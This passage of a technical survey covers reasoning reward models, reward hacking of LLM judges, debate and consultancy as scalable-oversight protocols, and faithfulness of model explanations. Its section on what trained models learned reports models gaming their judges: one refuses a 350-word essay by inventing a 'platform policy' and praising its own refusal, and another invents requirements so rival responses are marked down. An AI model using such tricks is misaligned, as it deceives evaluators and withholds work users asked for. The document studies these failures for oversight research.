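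Taking the reward from the probability of the chosen verdict's token works poorly after a critique, because that probability is close to 1 whether one response is slightly better or much better. Mean scores were less useful with LLM judges that reason first for the same reason.

To measure this downside, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same 40,500 comparisons. The generative model was clearly better at picking the preferred response. They then used each to train Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, where a model tries out responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The table shows Llama's AlpacaEval 2 results after training with the 3-billion-parameter reward models.

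| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5% |
| Verdict probability after a critique | 31.4% |
| Verdict probability with no critique | 32.4% |
| Number of rival responses beaten, after critiques | 36.4% |

The generative model lost most of its advantage when the researchers used its probabilities as the reward, and regained it when they ranked responses against each other. The comparison slightly favours the generative models because their training also included human-written feedback, while the scalar model's did not.

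### RM-R1, step by step

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained reward models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to reason at length before choosing between two responses. The version built on ordinary chat models works like this:

1. It reads the prompt and both responses and labels the task "reasoning" or "chat".
2. If it is a reasoning task, the model solves the problem itself. If it is a chat task, the model writes a rubric, gives each criterion a weight and justifies the choice.
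3. It compares the two responses against its solution or rubric, quoting or summarising them.
4. It ends with a verdict, A or B.

When RM-R1 compares the answers 57 and 47 to "What is 17 × 6 − 45?", it should first solve the problem itself and write its own answer, 57. This resembles commit-first judging but is looser, because RM-R1 has both responses in its input while it solves the problem, and no program checks that its verdict matches its solution.

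Training has two stages, starting with distillation from stronger models' critiques. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote critiques for slightly under 9,000 comparisons and got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong. For each wrong verdict, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty critique and the correct verdict and had it write a new critique.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 64,000 comparisons. RM-R1 writes seven judgments of each pair. A judgment gets a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If five of the seven verdicts are right, the mean is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each right judgment scores +0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. GRPO applies this score to every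 token of the judgment, including the critique, although the reward depends only on the verdict.

### How much the reasoning adds

Chen and colleagues compared RM-R1 with models trained to give only the verdict. They used three test sets: RewardBench; RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content despite distracting differences in style; and RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness in more than 49 kinds of situation. The figures below are accuracy in percent, and all the models have 32 billion parameters.

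| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, all the data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Distillation, then verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Full RM-R1 | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| Verdicts only, 9,000 examples | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Critiques and verdicts, same 9,000 examples | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |

Reasoning makes almost no difference on RewardBench but raises the score on RMB by about seven points. Most of the RMB gain is already present after distillation on 9,000 examples. Some of it may therefore come from knowledge distilled from Claude and o3, whose critiques contain far more information than an A or B label.

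*RM-R1* has a second set of ablations, which change how the model reasons. On RewardBench, reinforcement learning with a plain prompt raised the original model's score from 85.8% to 89.5%. Asking for rubrics brought it to 90.1%, sorting tasks into two types to 90.8%, and distillation to the final 91.4%.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) has a cleaner control, because its model learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no borrowed critiques. The control, DirectJudge, started from the same base model and learned from the same data but gave its verdict at once. The RewardBench results for the 32-billion-parameter versions are:

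| Category | DirectJudge | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Chat Hard | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Overall | 90.4% | 91.2% |

The overall gain of 0.8 points combines a large gain on mathematics and code with a loss on difficult conversation. Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern for chain of thought in general.

Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, suspected that reasoning judges spread their attention over too many criteria. Their branch-and-rethink model judges in two turns. In the first, it picks a few of nine criteria and notes possible problems with each response. In the second, it rereads the responses with those problems in mind and gives a verdict. Dropping the second turn lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's RMB score by 3.7 points. Accuracy also fell when the researchers added a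 third and a fourth turn, perhaps because the model found faults that weren't there.

### Where scalar models still win

The next table compares these models with INF-ORM, a strong scalar model. It also compares two smaller models. Jiao and colleagues measured the times on two H100 GPUs.

| Model | Reasons first? | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | No | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 0.25 |
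| RM-R1, 32B | Yes | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 10.3 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | Yes | 91.2 | 84.0 | 70.0 | – |
| Branch-and-rethink, 14B | Yes | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 15.9 |
| InternLM2, 7B | No | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 0.015 |
| RM-R1, 7B | Yes | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 5.1 |

INF-ORM beats every reasoning model on RewardBench and slightly beats one of them on RMB. At 7 billion parameters, RM-R1 and the scalar InternLM2 both average 73.9%, but RM-R1 takes 340 times as long. The critique-out-loud model in Chen and colleagues' tables scored 82.8% on RewardBench, well below the best scalar models.

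The evidence for reasoning before the reward comes from harder comparisons. INF-ORM is right on 91.8% of RM-Bench's easy comparisons but only 44.8% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The strongest RM-R1 model is right on 89.5% of the easy comparisons and 76.7% of the hard ones. *Reward Reasoning Model* also reports a gap when the task is to find the best of 32 answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA. Its 32-billion-parameter model chose a correct answer 77.4% of the time, against 55.8% for Skywork-Reward, a 27-billion-parameter scalar model. Skywork-Reward had scored higher on RewardBench, with 94.3% to the reasoning model's 91.2%.

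The tables show that a model can score well on RewardBench and still have serious weaknesses. But these scalar models date from 2024 or earlier and were trained on different data, so the tables are weak evidence about what a scalar model could do with the same data and effort.

### Voting over several critiques

A model that samples its critique can produce a different one each time, so developers can generate several judgments of the same pair and take the majority verdict. This does not work with a scalar model, which always returns the same number. Voting also partly solves the collapsed probability problem, since a vote of 5 to 3 indicates a closer contest than 8 to 0.

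Taking a majority vote over several critiques improves accuracy far less than it would if their mistakes were independent. With 16 votes, the 7-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model went from 82.2% to 84.8% on RewardBench, and the 32-billion-parameter one from 91.2% to 91.9%. If a judge were right 82% of the time and its mistakes were independent, a majority of just five votes would be right about 96% of the time. But the critiques all come from one model reading the same pair of responses, so they tend to contain the same mistakes.

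Voting quickly adds computation. Finding the best of 32 answers by knockout takes 31 comparisons, or 155 critiques with five votes on each. Using five votes per comparison raised the larger model's accuracy from 77.4% to 79.7%. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, eight votes per comparison raised the trained model's AlpacaEval 2 result from 36.4% to 37.8%.

### Does a better judge make a better teacher?

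A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to what happens when another model is trained for weeks to maximize the scores it gives. The usual failure is reward hacking, where the trained model learns to earn more reward without doing the task better.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. To have a fixed standard, they treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as correct. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores.

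The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and scores. They were then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where ŝ is the judge's score and s is GPT-OSS-120B's score. A judge that gives a 7 when GPT-OSS-120B gave a 9 receives a reward of about 0.95.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training three chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, GPT-OSS-120B scored their responses to 1,000 new prompts. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 means two raters agree perfectly.

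| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Trained models, as scored by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, given rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |

All of these judges ended up giving very high scores to the models trained against them. With the non-reasoning judges, the models' scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell as the judge's own scores rose, and using a larger judge only delayed this. A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on the fixed test did not predict whether training would succeed. Training failed with the 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics, which had the highest agreement, and succeeded with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which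 had the lowest agreement in the table.

Judges that reasoned less also did worse. The 8-billion-parameter judge normally wrote 982 tokens per judgment. Versions that wrote 200 or 43 tokens agreed less with GPT-OSS-120B, and models trained with them performed worse. The 43-token version led to the most reward hacking.

### What the trained models learned

Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that this success did not come from good answers. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbade writing text. It then wrote a marker suggesting that its response was over, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It followed this strategy consistently in more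 than 100 responses the researchers inspected.

GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented policy as real, reasoned that the refusal was therefore correct, and gave it a 9. Its prompt already contained rules against this kind of manipulation, and several attempts to strengthen those rules failed to stop it. The steadily rising scores reflected how well the model had learned to fool GPT-OSS-120B.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 and just behind o3. It scored only 39.1% on the harder general prompts. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the general prompts. It made up requirements that its own response met and added them to the user's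 request, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark the other response down for missing them.

So the reasoning judges were better only in that the models trained with them got higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B could detect hacking of the non-reasoning judges because it did not share their weaknesses. But the reasoning judges had learned to reason the way it did, so a trick that earned high scores from them also earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Human evaluators would have caught this immediately.

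### The opposite result in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov asked nearly the same question in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) and got the opposite answer. Their reference judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, gave verdicts without reasoning. It was trained to predict which of two stories had more votes on Reddit and was right 79% of the time. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, some to answer at once and some to think first, then used these judges to train story-writing models.

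The thinking judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the answer-only judge produced the better writer according to the 32-billion-parameter standard. The gap between the best versions averaged 126 Elo points, or about two wins in every three comparisons on the usual scale. Further training also raised one thinking judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the earlier version produced the better writer.

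The answer-only side's advantage doesn't show that reasoning hurts, because the two kinds of judge were trained differently. The answer-only judges learned from labelled examples, and the thinking judges learned by reinforcement learning. The advantage also may not hold outside this setup. When a different Qwen3 model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. High ratings also coincided with repetitive stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side opened with the same line.

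The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In both, the best teachers were the judges that worked most like the standard. These were reasoning judges for Liu and colleagues, whose standard reasoned, and answer-only judges for Raychev and colleagues, whose standard didn't. The thinking judges of Raychev and colleagues also had no reasoning from the standard to imitate, and when Liu and colleagues tried reasoning judges without that imitation stage, those failed too. Both experiments plausibly measured, in part, how closely the judge resembled the standard. If so, neither shows whether reasoning makes a judge a better teacher.

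Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. *Reward Reasoning Model* used its 32-billion-parameter judge to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions without answer keys, and the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA rose steadily. The paper did not train a second model with DirectJudge for comparison, so how much the judge's reasoning contributed is unknown.

Other recent results are less encouraging. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this judge did not become more accurate, but the same model gained 5.4 points when it was rewarded for correct answers instead.

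*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when a judge has been used to train a model, it rewards that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges do. The same effect appeared with an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. That grader had no opinions or reasoning to exploit, so a model can evidently learn whatever mistakes its grader rewards.

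### Is the critique the reason for the reward?

A reward model that writes a critique first may not base its reward on that critique, and the way developers train these models gives little assurance that it does. RM-R1's training reward depends only on its verdict. Roughly a quarter of the critiques it first learned to imitate came from a model that had already been given the correct verdict, so they were post-hoc explanations even though they appeared before the verdict. When Jiao and colleagues stopped checking the output format, their model learned to skip the reasoning and give only the verdict.

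In an example from *RM-R1*, the model reaches a sound verdict partly for a doubtful reason. Two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and RM-R1 correctly rates the second answer higher, partly because the first includes "vision loss", which its critique describes as untypical. But the disease can damage the retina and cause loss of vision. Because the verdict was right, training would have reinforced the mistaken criticism too.

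*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often picked the right response but wrote a critique that disagreed with the human one. In mathematics, a right answer after invalid reasoning was very rare. The difference makes sense because a judge choosing between two responses will be right half the time by guessing, while the answer to a math problem is much harder to guess.

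Some researchers now reward the critique as well as the verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) has the judge list its reasons and multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the list matches human reasons. The score is higher when the important reasons come first, and a correct verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human critiques into general criteria for grading critiques of other responses, and reports gains on seven reward-model benchmarks.

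These methods should produce better critiques, but comparing critiques with human reasons measures their plausibility rather than their faithfulness. To test faithfulness, researchers would have to alter the critique and see whether the verdict changes, as they have done with chains of thought.

The evidence that critiques affect verdicts is strongest where reasoning improves accuracy most. DirectJudge got 90.9% on RewardBench's Reasoning category and the reasoning model got 98.3%, so some of the reasoning model's verdicts probably depended on the written steps. The score of 9 for the refused essay probably did too, since the judge's written argument for it starts from the invented policy.

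### Tokens, delay and hardware

Training multiplies the compute needed for critiques, because the judge has to grade every response the model tries. At 982 tokens per judgment, grading eight responses to one prompt takes about 7,900 tokens. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train each chat model and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. Training for 1,200 steps took around 120 hours. Comparing responses in pairs took about six times as long as scoring them one at a time.

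Developers can avoid some of the delay by letting the model write its next batch of responses while the judge grades the previous one, as Chen and colleagues suggest. If each task takes ten seconds, a step takes ten seconds instead of twenty, but the total computation stays the same.

*Z-Reward* (2026), a paper on reward models for images, uses the critique only during training. A reasoning model estimates how likely each score is, and a second model learns to produce those probabilities directly. The second model grades quickly and keeps the spread of scores that a single critique would have narrowed, but it gives developers no written reasoning to inspect.

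## Debate and consultancy, where the answer comes before the argument

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Some methods that researchers study for this purpose deliberately put the answer first. Someone chooses an answer, a model acting as the expert argues for it, and a less informed judge decides whether to accept it. The best-known method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it.

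### Who picks the answer

In the four main protocols, the expert has an answer to defend before it writes its argument. The protocols differ in who chooses the answer and whether anyone argues against it.

| Protocol | Who fixes the answer | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | The experimenter, who assigns the wrong answer half the time | A case for one answer |
| Open consultancy | The expert, which defends the answer it prefers | A case for one answer |
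| Debate | The experimenter, who gives each debater a different answer | A case for each answer |
| Open debate | One debater, the protagonist, which defends the answer it prefers while its opponent gets the other | A case for each answer |

The judge knows the question and both possible answers before reading any arguments, but not which answer is right. For example, the question might be why the captain in a long story turns her ship around, with two possible answers: (A) fuel is low, or (B) she received a warning. The judge hasn't read the story, which supports A.

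- **Consultancy:** The experimenter assigns B. The consultant quotes a radio message and says that it explains the turn. The judge can ask what else the message said, then chooses. In a separate run, the consultant has to argue for A.
- **Open consultancy:** The model answers the question itself. If it misreads the story and picks B, it argues for B, and the judge hears nothing in favour of A.
- **Debate:** One debater gets A and quotes a line about the fuel gauge. The other gets B and quotes the radio message. In the next round, the first debater can point out that the message arrived after the turn.
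- **Open debate:** The model again picks B, so the debater defending B is the protagonist and the other has to defend A. The judge reads an ordinary debate, but the researchers can now measure how often the judge rejects a wrong answer that the model actually favours.

An argument for an assigned answer is post-hoc by design. In the notation used earlier, the expert writes from p(e | q, a), where someone else supplies a. The expert may not believe the answer, so the argument can't be a faithful account of how the expert reached it. This matters less in a debate, because the judge compares two advocates and doesn't have to trust either one's account of its own reasoning. Debate still needs the true answer to be easier to argue for than a false one. In consultancy, the judge has no opposing case to compare and can only ask questions.

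### Judges who cannot read the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. The experts could read the story, but the judges couldn't. A tool marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story. Debate and consultancy both ran for three rounds and had the same total word limit.

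| What the judge had | Human judges | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The experts in these tests were versions of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models would do. An LLM judge that could read the story scored 92.5%.

The researchers also made the experts more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, because consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for the truth, so they have more room to improve at arguing for falsehoods.

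Much of the benefit came from the quotations. LLM judges were most accurate when the experts could only quote the story, less accurate when they could both quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Letting the experts argue helped the side with the wrong answer. The reliance on verified quotations limits what the experiment shows about debate, since many real disputes have no text that a tool can check quotations against.

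Judges did not benefit from asking the debaters questions. Human judges were equally accurate whether they took part or just read the transcript.

### When the expert chooses its own side

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The experts were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. These models are also old now. Debate generally beat consultancy. Most judges did better with debate than alone when they couldn't see an article the experts had read, although reading the article themselves was better still. When the judge had the same information as the experts, debate helped little or not at all, and it made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate as a judge.

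Telling the judge to reason before its verdict did not improve accuracy and often lowered it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better reasoning from the experts. The experts did their thinking in a private section that the judge never saw.

For the open protocols, the researchers asked the expert model each question directly and then selected the existing transcripts in which it defended the answer it had given. On text questions with no hidden article, the model picked the right answer 84% of the time. Judges in open consultancy tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. Compared with them, judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

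Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose that an open-consultancy judge is right 95% of the time when the expert is right and 15% when it is wrong, while the figures for open debate are 88% and 45%. With an expert that is right 84% of the time, the totals are

open consultancy: 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.15 = 0.82

open debate: 0.84 × 0.88 + 0.16 × 0.45 = 0.81

The debate judge catches three times as many wrong answers but has slightly lower overall accuracy. These figures are invented, but they match the direction of the actual results.

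*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case of this problem, a protocol called OpenTrust in which the expert picks an answer and the judge always believes it. With an expert that is right 84% of the time, this judge would score 84% and provide no oversight. Ordinary consultancy has the opposite flaw as a baseline, because half the time the judge hears only the wrong side. Beating it may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one.

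Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues solve this by scoring the expert both when it argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 in the first case and the false answer a probability of 0.6 in the second, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. A positive score means that the expert gains by telling the truth, so the researchers don't have to assume how often it would choose to. Like Kenton and colleagues, they found no significant difference between debaters who spoke at the same time and debaters who took turns.

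### A critic that is free to agree

In open debate, the second debater must still oppose the protagonist, even when the protagonist is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that requirement. A proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then decided whether it agreed, and each argued for its own position. Because neither had to argue against its own view, open consultancy was a fairer baseline here.

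The critic helped in three of five pairings of experts and judges. In those pairings, the judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in open consultancy and rejected right ones about as often. In the other two pairings, the critic had no measurable effect. It was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judges tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. That may be why it didn't help, but five pairings are too few to establish this.

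Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A developer could therefore save computation by asking for only an answer, one independent critique and a verdict.

### Talking to a model that is usually right

Real users and evaluators usually consult a model that picks its own answer and is right more often than not. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell when such a model is wrong. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

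Study 1 had 192 participants and used GPT-3.5. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it beforehand. The procedure was:

1. Participants picked an answer and gave a probability that it was right, before any contact with the model.
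2. Half of them read two arguments by a GPT model, one for each answer.
3. All of them questioned the model freely.
4. They gave a final answer and probability.

Working alone, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After talking to the model they were right 71% of the time, still below the model's 75%. Final accuracy was 73% for participants who had read both arguments and 69% for those who hadn't, but reading the arguments did not significantly increase how much participants improved from their first answer to their last.

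The arguments did make people defer less to the model. Participants who had read them moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 in log-odds on average, compared with 1.60 for those who hadn't. For someone who started at 50%, those shifts would raise confidence in the model's answer to about 74% and 83%. When the model's earlier answer was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were right more often than those who hadn't.

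This gain is compatible with the lack of a clear overall benefit. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 16-point gain on those would raise overall accuracy by only 4 points. However, the gain came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. Also, in 20 of the 72 conversations in which a participant overcame a wrong answer, the model supported the right answer instead of repeating its earlier mistake. In another 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies.

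However, people who had read both sides gave less accurate final probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the other group. The Brier score measures the squared error of stated probabilities, so lower is better. Recchia and colleagues point out that the other group deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right, which improves the score without requiring any skill at spotting errors.

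### Research that confirms the answer

Study 2 gave people more time and outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers recorded a probability, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and recorded a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI tools and recorded a final probability. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and its actual accuracy was again 75%. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4.

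The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. When experts reviewed the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, they thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, but it persisted in a second wave of participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter published version, includes some participants' explanations. One had found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Another researched the suggested points to see whether they agreed with the AI and found that they did.

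The participants checked whether the evidence fitted the model's answer, but it might have fitted the other answer equally well. Someone who correctly judged the strength of each piece of evidence would, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers. The participants gained confidence in them, so either they misjudged the evidence or the sources they found were misleading. The set contained only twelve wrong answers, so a few questions with misleading sources could account for much of the effect.

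Separating these explanations would require a large group that does the same research without seeing the model's answer. The study had ten such people. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main study, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may have moved people's scores towards the model's own accuracy, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones, but ten people are too few to establish this.

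Recchia and colleagues worry that the same bias could weaken better protocols through what they call implicit consultancy, where a judge knows or guesses the model's claim before a debate starts. For example, if the question is whether a model is telling the truth when it says it shares its developers' goals, the judge already knows which answer the model would give.

### Judges with views of their own

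In two other experiments, human judges recorded a view before reading either a debate or a consultancy. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease, with GPT-4o arguing the cases. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

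The consultancy average conceals large movements in both directions:

| Judge's recorded view | Consultant argued for | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 18.9% |

About half the judges who had recorded the right answer abandoned it when a consultant argued against it. Judges were less likely to abandon a right answer in debates, at least if they held mainstream beliefs. Those judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Among sceptics, final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

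The newest of these experiments used a much stronger expert, Claude Opus 4.5. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, across five versions of the experiment. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the basic debate condition and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancy.

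The debate group started ten points lower, so part of its rise may be a return towards the average. Its final lead over consultancy was about nine points, but the percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the gap could be due to chance. Two other groups read a debate before discussing it and improved by 11 and 4 points from reading alone. These gains also suggest that debate helps, but neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

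LLM judges had mixed results with the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a belief about the topic in its instructions, debate strengthened that belief. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. These beliefs were artificial, so they may not work like a model's own first answer.

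Both experiments compared debate with consultants who had to argue for an assigned answer, so neither tested it against open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses the answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant.

### Whether to record a view first

It seems sensible for a judge to write down a view before learning which answer the model favours. Researchers can then tell whether the judge already knew the answer, and can measure harmful changes of mind separately from helpful ones. Rahman and colleagues needed this record to find how much judges switched answers while the average stayed the same.

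It is unknown whether recording an initial view improves the final judgment, because every participant in these experiments recorded one. Participants in both of Recchia's studies recorded a probability first and still moved towards the model's wrong answers. In Rahman's experiment, half the judges who were initially correct gave up their recorded view after facing a consultant who argued for the wrong answer. So a recorded view offers weak protection if the judge can revise it after hearing only one side.

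Making a judge's first view binding, as with commit-first LLM judges, would not work for judges who know so little. People in Study 1 were right 55% of the time on their own. If they were equally accurate on every question and accepted the model's answer only when it matched theirs, they would accept 45% of its wrong answers and reject 45% of its right ones. A first view is more useful after some research, so the sensible order is to research the question, record a view, and only then look at the model's answer. The ten unassisted people in Study 2 completed the first two steps but were not then shown the answer, so the study did not test whether they could use it well.

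For experiments, Recchia and colleagues recommend considering the opposite order, showing judges the model's answer first to test whether a protocol still works when the judge is already inclined to believe that answer.

### Making the debater commit first

A debate can also require debaters to commit early. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the first debater, Alice, makes a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and states whether each one is true. The second debater, Bob, then chooses one to challenge, so Alice has to commit before she knows which one he will examine. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge directly.

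Suppose that they agree to accept a claim if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, no more than half the papers really support it, so she has misreported at least one-sixth of them. Bob picks at random from the two-thirds she listed as supporting it, and his chance of finding a false report is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her breakdown is too sensitive to small errors.

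Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters under these rules, but the protocol may have to run many times. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, Bob is sure to catch a lie in only one run out of 64 on average. The proof also takes the human's verdicts on the small claims as given, so it offers no protection against a judge who already trusts Alice.

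## Reasoning models that think first and reply with the answer first

Many chat assistants now work through a question in a separate channel and then write a reply that opens with the conclusion. The reasoning can improve the answer, and the user still finds the answer in the first line. However, the explanation in the reply may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

### From the reasoning channel to the reply

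Let r be the private reasoning, a the answer at the top of the reply and e the explanation below it. The model generates them in this order:

r from p(r | q), then a from p(a | q, r), then e from p(e | q, r, a)

In some products, a summarizer also writes a summary of r for readers. This summary appears in none of the three probabilities, so a misleading summary doesn't affect the answer.

Unlike an ordinary answer-first model, a reasoning model has r in its context when it explains its answer. Its explanation is therefore more likely to match how it reached the answer, but a match isn't guaranteed. Suppose the model first writes 17 × 6 = 92, notices the mistake, splits 17 into 10 and 7, and gets 60 + 42 = 102. Its reply may read "57, because 17 × 6 = 102 and 102 − 45 = 57", without mentioning the mistake.

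That omission is harmless, because a valid calculation shows that the answer is 57 however the model found it. It matters more when the explanation can't prove the answer. If a model recommends rejecting a job applicant and cites a gap in their employment history, the reader needs to know whether the gap led to the recommendation or whether something else did, such as the applicant's address. Hint tests have shown that even the reasoning channel often omits what influenced an answer, and the reply can leave out more.

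Users also can't tell from the layout of the reply whether the model reasoned at all. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares AI companies' documented features, notes that Anthropic's adaptive thinking lets the model decide when and how much to think on each request. If the model skips the thinking, it samples the first line of its reply directly from p(a | q), but the reply has the same layout.

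### What the companies show

OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes how GPT-5.5 uses internal reasoning tokens before it produces a response. Developers can adjust the amount of reasoning through an effort setting. OpenAI now lists seven values, from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. Developers can't read the reasoning itself. According to *Beyond Training*, they get the number of reasoning tokens and, at most, a summary.

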